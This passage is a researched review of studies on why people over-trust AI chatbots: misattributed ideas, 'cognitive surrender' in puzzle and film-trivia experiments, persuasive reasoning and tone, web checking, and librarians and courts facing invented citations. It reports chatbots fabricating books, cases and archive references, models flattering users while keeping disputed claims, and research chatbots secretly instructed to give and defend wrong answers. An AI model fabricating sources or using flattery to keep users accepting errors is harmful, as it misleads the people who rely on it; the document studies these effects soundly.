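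Other attempts to reproduce the effect on confidence have had mixed results. *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi) found that features such as Google's instant answer boxes made people more confident in their own knowledge. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge what they know.

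Flanagin and Lew tested the explanation based on speed. They gave 178 people 15 trivia questions and told one group to search for the answers immediately. A second group had to think for six seconds first, and a third had to answer all the questions before searching for any. The third group rated their thinking ability lower than the other two and expected to do worse on a future quiz without a search engine. Thinking for six seconds made no significant difference to either measure, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated their memory.

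This suggests that speed matters less than having to commit to an answer. A person who has typed "I don't know" can't easily believe later that they knew the answer all along. Ward's 25-second delay may have worked because it gave people enough time to realise that they had no answer. Writing down one's own answer before asking an AI preserves an independent check, and it may also make clear afterwards what the person knew and what came from the AI.

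It is unclear whether chatbots have a stronger effect than Google. Like Google's answer boxes, they give a quick answer with little around it to make the source memorable. But users have to ask the chatbot a question and it replies in sentences, which may remind them that the answer isn't theirs.

### More confident and more dependent

If people credit themselves with what an AI told them, they can become more dependent on it while feeling less dependent. In Kruglanski's terms, they rank themselves higher as a source on the subject, although much of what they know about it came from the AI. They may then consult the AI less, or consult it and find that its answers match their views. Researchers who measured only how often people gave up their own view for the AI's would classify them as independent.

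Forgetting that an idea came from an AI matters most when a check fails. A lawyer might read about a case in a chatbot's answer and, a month later, believe she learned about it at law school. She then searches for the case and finds nothing. If she remembered the source, she would have only the chatbot's answer to weigh against the failed search. Because she also has what seems to be her own memory of the case, she has more reason to suspect that the database is missing it.

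Source errors also distort what users learn about the AI's reliability. Zindulka and colleagues point out that someone who discovers an AI's mistake and remembers it as their own may think less of their own expertise. But the AI's reputation doesn't suffer. In Wegner's theory, shared memory depends on people updating their view of what each partner knows, and they can't do that properly if they attribute mistakes to the wrong partner.

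To see how large this distortion could be, suppose that a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a user 5% of the time, and that each contributes the same number of claims. If the user mixes up the sources as often as people mixed up the ideas in Zindulka's experiment, and later learns which claims were wrong, the chatbot will seem wrong about 16% of the time and the user about 10%. The gap will seem to be 6 points instead of 15, so the user will underestimate how much better their own judgement is than the chatbot's. If the chatbot were more accurate, they would underestimate its advantage instead.

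Nobody has shown that a person who forgets an AI was the source of an idea then counts the AI's next answer as confirmation, although the memory errors that would allow this are common. In the experiments on source memory, Zindulka and colleagues didn't have the chatbot repeat its ideas, and Metzger and colleagues didn't ask people whether they believed the trivia.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend software that records what the AI contributed, so that users don't have to rely on memory. But the people in their experiment were about as confident when they wrongly claimed an AI's idea as when they correctly credited it to the AI, so they would have had little reason to check the record.

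## What makes people defer to an AI over their own judgement?

When a chatbot answers a question, people can accept the answer, work out their own or admit they don't know. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) groups the influences on this choice under three judgements: how likely the AI is to be right, how likely the person is to be right, and how much a mistake would matter. A fluent answer may make the AI seem more reliable, and an unfamiliar subject may make people doubt themselves. Two sets of experiments from 2026 found that people often side with a wrong AI, though both used an AI that was wrong far more often than people would expect.

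### Logic puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Psychologists use puzzles like this in the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people question an answer that comes to them easily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave seven such puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments and registered their predictions in advance.

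The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot shown next to each puzzle. The chatbot ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People with the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles.

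The table shows how many puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments. The columns for right and wrong chatbots include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

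Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who worked alone. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

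In the second experiment, 485 people did the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% when people worked without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People with 30 seconds and a correct chatbot therefore did much better than people with unlimited time and no help.

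In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%).

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of their reasoning, as they do with a calculator. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes between asking an AI to research a question before deciding it oneself and believing something mainly because the AI endorsed it.

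Surrender means accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, but Shaw and Nave identified it from people's answers. They counted anyone who opened the chat and then gave its wrong answer as having surrendered, even if that person had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

### Did 73% or 80% follow the wrong answers?

News reports give two figures, 80% and 73%, for how often people followed the chatbot when it was wrong. Both cover only the occasions when someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. The 80% is from the first experiment, as Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. The 73% combines all three experiments, including the people who had a time limit and those who got pay and feedback. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong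 answer, so they followed it on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Even this overstates how often the chatbot overrode people's own judgement, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points, although people opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, they got about 27 fewer puzzles right for every 100 on which they consulted a wrong chatbot. In the other roughly 53 of the 80 times that people followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

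Researchers can observe deference more directly by asking people to decide before they hear from the AI. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

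### Why did people stop saying "I don't know"?

People can also defer to an AI by giving its answer when they would otherwise have given none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In each of five experiments, some participants could get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong about these details. All participants could leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

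The Tom's Guide article *I put ChatGPT to the test* credits what appears to be this study to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but the study's authors work in Paris, Rome and Milan. Those two institutions published a different study in 2025, a survey of office workers.

When AI advice was available, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* leads with the second result, the largest drop in the five experiments. The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. People in the paid groups gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

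| | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third experiment, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth experiment, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

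In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after every question, which may have encouraged guessing and so reduced how often they declined to answer. In the fourth, they got a reminder of the payment rule each time. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically and the results hardly changed, so people don't seem to commit to advice because they asked for it.

The AI overrode some of what people knew, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Without payment, people got about 28% of the questions right on their own and 9% right with the AI, so the AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one on nearly one question in five. Some of those right answers would have been lucky guesses, but others must have been things people remembered from the film but gave up when the AI contradicted them.

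The AI also made people overconfident. In the third experiment, unpaid people without the AI gave an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% right. With the AI, their confidence was 76 and they got 10% right. Under this payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so someone who is 76% sure should answer. Their mistake was trusting the AI too much. In the fourth experiment, overconfidence would have cost the average paid participant with the AI about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

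### Does visible reasoning make an AI more persuasive?

Many chatbots display a "chain of thought", or a summary of it, before their answers. The model generates this text while working towards an answer, but it may not accurately reflect how the model got there. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make software look like something that thinks, which makes handing a judgement over to it seem sensible.

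Lack and colleagues argue that for people to defer to an AI, it must seem to know more than they do, as well as visibly reason. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since we all know people who can think but whom we would never ask to work out a drug dose. Lack and colleagues say that decades of publicity about machines outperforming experts have encouraged the belief that AI knows more. Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

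In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to hard physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with the figures for wrong answers calculated from other statistics in the paper.

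| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A separate argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing an AI's full reasoning raised acceptance by 15 points for right answers and only two for wrong ones, which suggests that people got something useful out of it. These figures don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. With 25 people in each group, though, even the 15-point difference is uncertain. A more modest conclusion is that people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers after seeing the reasoning.

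The participants rated the reasoning and the summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. If visible reasoning persuades people, it may not be because they feel they understand it.

### Fluency and confident tone

People seem to treat an answer without hedges as a confident one. *Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of how people respond to phrases such as "I'm not sure", left out unhedged answers because earlier work had found that people rarely override them. Chatbots give many of their answers without hedges.

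Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested tone separately from content. Each of 800 people saw a picture and description of a moral situation, with an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning and worded it in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it included invented details, but only 39% where it skipped a necessary step. They also reported errors in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound.

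Confident wording cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but made no measurable difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI. A confident tone may therefore make people less critical of the reasoning without making them more willing to defer. The estimate pools responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so people may simply have become more reluctant to report errors. The questions were also moral ones, on which most people already have opinions, so tone might matter more for a question about tax law.

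People's beliefs about an AI, as well as its wording, can influence whether they defer to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. But an insistent tone can evidently put some people on their guard. A student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of people learning software engineering, called AI an "intelligent gaslighter" because it was often helpful but kept insisting that it was right.

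### Who defers and who resists?

In the puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Among people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer, those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following it rather than solving the puzzle. Higher scores on a short intelligence test and on a scale of how much people enjoy thinking each cut those odds by more than half.

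Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some of the link could arise because people who had just relied on the chatbot described themselves as more trusting. People who can solve a puzzle can also see when the chatbot's answer is wrong, which would explain the intelligence result without any difference in how independent people are by temperament.

General attitudes towards automation matter much less in Milella and Cabitza's (2026) survey, *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*. "Algority" is their word for people's tendency to grant algorithms the authority they might otherwise give human experts. They asked 610 people, most of them under 26, about imaginary situations. In one, a navigation system tells a driver on the way to a friend's house to turn left, but the friend has said to turn right. They also asked whether people would rather have a human or an AI judge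 them in a criminal trial, a job interview or a mortgage application.

In Milella and Cabitza's study, trust in automation was the best predictor of siding with the AI, but its significant correlations with people's answers ranged only from 0.15 to 0.26, so even the strongest accounts for less than 7% of the variation between people. Those who cared more about respecting authority were slightly less inclined to want an AI involved in judging them in a criminal trial, so deference to AI doesn't seem to be an extension of ordinary obedience. Milella and Cabitza consider most of the differences too small to matter in practice. They collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when chatbots were new to most people. What people say they would do with an imaginary navigator may also differ from what they do on a real road.

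In a survey by Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft Research, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI (The Decoder, *GenAI turns knowledge workers from problem solvers to AI output verifiers*). Those with more confidence in the AI said they thought less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability said they thought more critically (ScienceBlog, *AI Tools Make Workers Less Critical, More Confident, Microsoft Study Finds*). The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and someone who has stopped checking an AI's work may not notice.

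General traits may predict so little because the same person treats AI differently from one task to the next. Yang and Ma identified five kinds of epistemic relationship with AI. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports that they found these among academic users. In Alnasser and colleagues' summary, the relationships range from using AI as an instrument to letting it displace other authorities, and also include abstention. They vary with the task, the field and the user's expertise. A historian might let a chatbot settle a question about statistics but refuse to consult it about the Tudors, and a single score for "trust in AI" would not capture that difference.

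### People also reject right answers

Before chatbots, research on advice mostly found that people listen too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when going halfway would have made them more accurate. People also tend to avoid software after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call "algorithm aversion".

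Some teams working with AI miss its correct advice more often than they are misled by its wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer. When they were right at first, wrong AI advice misled them 1.7% of the time. Strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice from another AI 64.5% of the time, so some of this apparent independence was deference to the AI that agreed with them.

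The puzzle experiments show a similar loss, which can be easy to overlook when the behavior is called "cognitive surrender." When the chatbot was right in the first experiment, people still got 29% of the puzzles wrong. After opening the chat, they rejected its right answers only 7% of the time, which accounts for about four of the 29 percentage points. Nearly all the rest came from puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. The novices in Palod's experiment rejected 39% of the right answers when they saw no explanation, but they had good reason to be suspicious because half of the answers were wrong.

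### Do unrealistic error rates explain the results?

The main objection to these experiments is that they penalize people for deferring to a chatbot, a habit that usually gives them the right answer. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and nearly always wrong about the films. Someone whose own chatbot is right 95% of the time has good reason to follow it when unsure, and would do badly in either study despite reasoning sensibly.

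Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results, because their AI was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know how unreliable it was, since they never learned the model's name or which of their answers were right. Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on how accurate they could reasonably expect it to be. When the researchers put the same questions to three more advanced models, all three failed on one question but were often right on the others. People working alone got only about 28% right, so relying on one of those models might well have helped. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

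Access to the chatbot helped people even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where it was wrong half the time. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If people had behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have helped them until the chatbot was wrong about 64% of the time, and at an error rate of 5% they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. These figures depend on how hard people find the puzzles, but they show that following wrong answers in an experiment doesn't mean that using the AI is a bad policy. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

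The results for pay and feedback are harder to reconcile with the objection. If people were following the chatbot only because they expected it to be reliable, learning about its errors should have made them warier of all its advice. Instead, people who got pay and feedback rejected more wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. They could catch many of the errors but didn't until they had a reason to try.

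Shaw and Nave offered pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues offered pay alone, and their participants asked for advice less often when they had the choice and were five to seven percentage points more accurate. In the last two experiments, pay didn't make people without the AI more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from how people used the advice and not from how well they remembered the films. Saving effort can be rational for volunteers in an experiment who have nothing at stake, but a lawyer who saves the same effort on a court filing has a great deal at stake.

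Even with pay and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers after opening the chat. Seven puzzles may be too few to unlearn a habit, and some of these people would have made the same mistakes alone. Feedback outside the laboratory doesn't always lead people back to their own judgement either. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* describes two students who got stuck on code an AI had helped them write and asked AI for more help. One got a clear explanation from a newer model. The other watched the AI change "a ton of things at once" and couldn't tell whether it was on the right track.

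No independent group appears to have repeated the puzzle experiments yet. The film experiments are the closest to a replication, and they support the finding that people adopt wrong answers and become more confident. Other researchers have borrowed the term without testing the idea. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), for example, interprets a decline in how much students learned from maths problems as large-scale surrender, but spending less time on the problems would also reduce learning.

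A fairer test would vary how often the chatbot is wrong, from perhaps 5% to 50%, and have people write down their own answers before they see its advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research on automation in which people check a system less as they come to trust it. So although a more reliable chatbot would mislead people less often overall, they might be more likely to accept each of its mistakes.

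## What do people do with the result when they check an AI's answer?

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually look it up online. If people did this whenever an answer was unreliable, and believed what they found, a chatbot's errors would do little harm. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a chatbot that was wrong half the time, let them search the web freely, and logged the pages they opened.

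### Who looks anything up?

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, each shown with the chatbot's reply. Everyone saw three right replies and three wrong ones. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot told some people it was Asian elephants. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button for a Google search, or go to any other website, and they earned ten pence for each right answer.

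Most people looked things up either every time or not at all. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, not counting chatbots or AI-written search summaries. Another 63 never opened one, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions but not others. People were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

People's own accounts don't match this well. Afterwards, 115 of them said they had checked only in certain circumstances, often when an answer sounded wrong, but at least 61 of those 115 must have opened ordinary pages on every question or on none. Some may have been selective about consulting other AI tools, but people's checking seems to have been more consistent than they realised.

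Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of not opening ordinary pages. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to send the chatbot another message, so some of them were probably doing a circular check. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end. Someone who had looked up six answers and found several wrong would have good reason to report less trust, so checking may have lowered trust, as well as low trust leading people to check. The sample is also unusual, because most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

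### Did looking things up help?

The table shows how the odds of a correct answer changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each activity, after adjusting for trust, confidence and other measures. Only the figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Activity | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening ordinary web pages | −13% | +8% | −3% |
| Opening other AI tools or summaries | **+70%** | +12% | **+22%** |
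| Sending the chatbot messages | +19% | +25% | **+22%** |

The figures for ordinary web pages may understate how much checking usually helps. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions around facts on which sources disagree, and they chose the chatbot's wrong answers by looking for the most common misleading answer in search results. A search was therefore likely to turn up the same mistake. One question asked which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant diversity. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked ahead of Colombia. People who accepted Venezuela after reading that article were hardly deferring to the chatbot, since they had found a source that supported that answer.

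These figures are also only associations, because people chose when to look. Someone who finds a question hard will tend both to open more pages and to get it wrong, which could hide a benefit of looking.

The result for other AI tools has a similar weakness. People who used these tools more over the whole experiment were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more than usual. That points to a difference between people, perhaps in skill or effort, rather than an effect of the second AI's answers. Yazan and colleagues still suggest a second AI as an alternative to searching several websites. Their data give this little support, since the benefit was clear only when the chatbot was already right. A second AI may help people keep a right answer without helping them catch a wrong one, although the gap between 70% and 12% could be due to chance.

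The log recorded each page's address but not its contents, so it could look the same for three people: one who read about the dolphins and switched, one who read about the dolphins and stayed with the elephants, and one who found a page that gave elephants as the answer. Only the second person sided with the AI after a failed check.

Participants most often said they chose between sources by checking whether several agreed, and some said they preferred the search results if these contradicted the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues suspect that many were less strict, seeing the chatbot's answer first and accepting it once a single page agreed. They may be right, but a list of web addresses isn't enough to confirm it.

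People's knowledge of AI seems to have affected how they judged what they found when they checked. Those who rated themselves more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were no more likely to check, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and others in which people answered medical questions with an AI's help and could also use outside sources. Searching the web made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

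### When a search makes a false claim look true

People who search online to check a claim can miss an error or even become more likely to believe it. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments, published by Aslett and others in 2024, in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news articles became 18 to 22% more likely to rate them as true. If that is a relative increase, then for every 50 people who would have believed a false article without searching, about 60 believed it after searching. Aslett and colleagues also found that people with lower digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results.

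A search can easily turn up support for a false claim, because the people who repeat it use the same words, while those who know better may never have written about it. How much a supporting page should count depends on how often false claims have one too. If a reader is 50% confident in a claim, and would find a supporting page for 80% of true claims of this kind and 70% of false ones, finding one should raise their confidence to only 53%. If they wrongly believe that just 10% of false claims have such support, their confidence will rise to 89%.

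Invented references gain support in the same way. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* describes a citation for a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", which a professor had found in at least 400 papers by 2017. No such paper exists, and chatbots were not involved. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI, and ten of its 15 books were imaginary. beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, which quotes an article by the news site 404 Media, reports that people then asked for the imaginary books at the library, with a newspaper rather than a chatbot as their source.

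### What did a friendlier chatbot change?

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbots had a warm style. They gave the same answers as the neutral ones, but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the subject further. The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers.

When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict and they feel unsure. But the odds of agreeing with the warm version were also nearly double when the chatbot was right, though that result just missed statistical significance. Across all the questions, the increase could be due to chance. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether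 it was right or wrong.

Warmth also did not clearly make people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The two results are compatible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

### Doubting an answer and using it anyway

Some people notice that something is wrong, raise it with the chatbot, and end up accepting the error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that a few people appeared to do this. They gave 77 people recruited at two universities a chatbot with hidden instructions to include plausible errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

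Each person did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness to someone stranded on the moon or in the desert. They summarised a 700-word science article with help from a chatbot that got 11 of the article's details wrong. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen using advice with 20 errors, such as false admission prices, which they could have caught with the search engine on their screen.

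Liu and colleagues recorded people's clicks, scrolling and typing, cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and used software to group similar stretches. They compared the groups with how much the planted errors had influenced each person's finished work. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task first, and several said they already had a rough idea of their own before they used the chatbot.

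The most relevant pattern involved nine people in the ranking task who sat idle on the task page for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat. One wrote, "But there is no air on the moon?", a sound objection to one of the planted claims, that matches are crucial for survival there. Yet the pattern appeared only among people whose rankings the chatbot had strongly influenced. One participant recalled, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

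Liu and colleagues interpret these people as having sensed a problem but failed to act on it by consulting an outside source. They mention time pressure, weak motivation and the persuasiveness of AI as possible reasons. But the participant who was convinced did act on his doubt by asking the chatbot for reasons. It gave him false ones, and he changed his mind. Someone who submits the chatbot's ranking while still thinking it is wrong has instead overruled their own judgement. The recordings look the same in both cases, but researchers could distinguish them by asking people privately, after the chat, how useful they thought each item was.

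The evidence for this finding is also weak. It comes from one of 154 groups that the software produced, although Liu and colleagues tested whether each group's link with reliance appeared in held-out data too. Each person had a single score for the whole task, so the scores don't show whether the person who asked about air then ranked the matches highly. The chatbot had also been instructed to defend its errors.

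### Taking a doubt back to the chatbot

An ordinary chatbot might have conceded the point about the moon, though the 14 models that Alnasser and colleagues tested kept their claims in 65% of replies to scripted challenges. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise, agreement or an apology, and openly pushed back in only 2%. A typical reply therefore sounded accommodating but kept the original claim. Users may mistake the friendly tone for a correction. Alnasser and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test it, since no human users took part.

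Models kept a claim more often than usual when the challenge attacked the evidence for it ("That's baseless"), by about 5 percentage points on factual questions and 9 on requests for advice. Overall, they named a specific source in only 12% of their replies. Reactions to being told that a fact was wrong varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 points more often than its own average, while a small DeepSeek model did so 25 points less often than its own.

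Holding firm was usually right in this experiment, because about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct. The researchers challenged right and wrong answers in the same way, so nearly all the factual challenges disputed a correct answer.

A user who comes back after a failed check is more likely than usual to have received a wrong answer, because wrong answers fail checks more often. Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, but 40% of the answers that fail a particular user's check are wrong. A chatbot that always stands by its answers will then mislead this user in 40% of these exchanges, and one that always gives way will retract a correct answer in the other 60%. The experiment contained too few wrong answers to show whether models stand by their answers more often when they are right.

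Models dropped their claim in 15% of replies but replaced it with a different one in only 1.5%, so backing down also rarely gave the user a better answer. Alnasser and colleagues cite research by Kumaran and others in which models were too confident in their first answer and then overreacted to criticism, which would make it hard to interpret a model's decision to keep or drop a claim.

The most helpful reply may be one that refers the user to another source. Models pointed to an outside authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. They did so in only 6% of replies to factual questions, which a catalogue or reference book could often settle.

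None of the challenges included the result of a check, such as a library catalogue having no record of a book. The models also had no web access. Many chatbots now do, and one that searches again before it replies may find new evidence, so asking it again is not always purely circular. The chatbot used by Yazan and colleagues could search the web, and people were right slightly more often on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did.

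### Patrons who doubt the librarian

Some people ask librarians and archivists for help when their searches find nothing. Alison Macrina, the director of the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media that librarians were seeing patrons get defensive about a chatbot's recommendations. She said that, in effect, more people trusted the chatbot over the librarian.

Her remarks drew on early results from her organisation's survey of library workers. Wilson (2026), in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, reports that 555 people responded within three weeks in autumn 2025. They mentioned hallucinated materials and "unquestioning belief in AI summaries" among the effects on patrons, but Wilson gives no percentages. The survey also had a declared slant, since the invitation, which Guild (2025) passed on to academic librarians in *LFP*, describes the organisation's "skeptical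 approach toward AI adoption" and a focus mostly on AI's potential harms. This anecdotal evidence from staff who volunteered their impressions makes it believable that some patrons side with a chatbot against a librarian, but it can't show how many do.

The best-known figure comes from the Library of Virginia. Sarah Falls, who runs its services for researchers, told *Scientific American* that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, adds that only some of these questions contain invented citations, and doesn't explain how the library arrived at the estimate. According to Gizmodo's account of the interview, Falls suggested that people don't believe librarians who explain that a record doesn't exist. Vergano's article contains no such remark, and the 15% doesn't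 measure how often people disbelieve librarians.

Falls did say that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book normally leaves traces in many catalogues, so its absence from all of them is strong evidence that it doesn't exist, but a letter may exist only in one box that no archivist has listed page by page. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian who spoke to 404 Media, searches his library's catalogue and then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If a title is missing from both, he allows that it might still be a home-made magazine or a broadcast, but he becomes suspicious if it is supposed to be an ordinary book.

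Librarians also keep looking after a first search finds nothing. The Library of Virginia describes how two of its staff failed to find a journal article from the 1970s in the journal itself, online indexes and WorldCat, then searched printed indexes and the endnotes of the author's books. The same persistence wastes a lot of time when the source of a request is a chatbot. In a 2026 post, the library says its librarians receive a growing number of queries about historical documents that an AI has said the library holds but that don't exist. According to Vergano, the library plans to limit the time its staff spend on verification and to ask researchers to say if a reference came from AI.

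In an *Important notice* about its archive, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that chatbots make up catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. It adds that a missing reference doesn't mean the organisation is withholding information. The citation may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or an AI may have invented the reference. This suggests that some people had accused the archive of hiding things, though the notice describes no particular case.

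Someone who suspects an archive of hiding sensitive files can keep believing a chatbot after any number of failed checks. If the archive does hide such files, a search for one will find nothing whether or not it exists, so an empty result is no evidence against the chatbot. The lawyer in Mata v. Avianca made a milder excuse for his empty search, guessing that the case was unpublished or hard to access. Archives do restrict some files, so the suspicion is not absurd, but the person needs a reason for it besides the chatbot's claim that the file is there.

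### Court cases since Mata v. Avianca

Courts have seen many more invented legal authorities since 2023. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where a party relied on material that an AI had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026, the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

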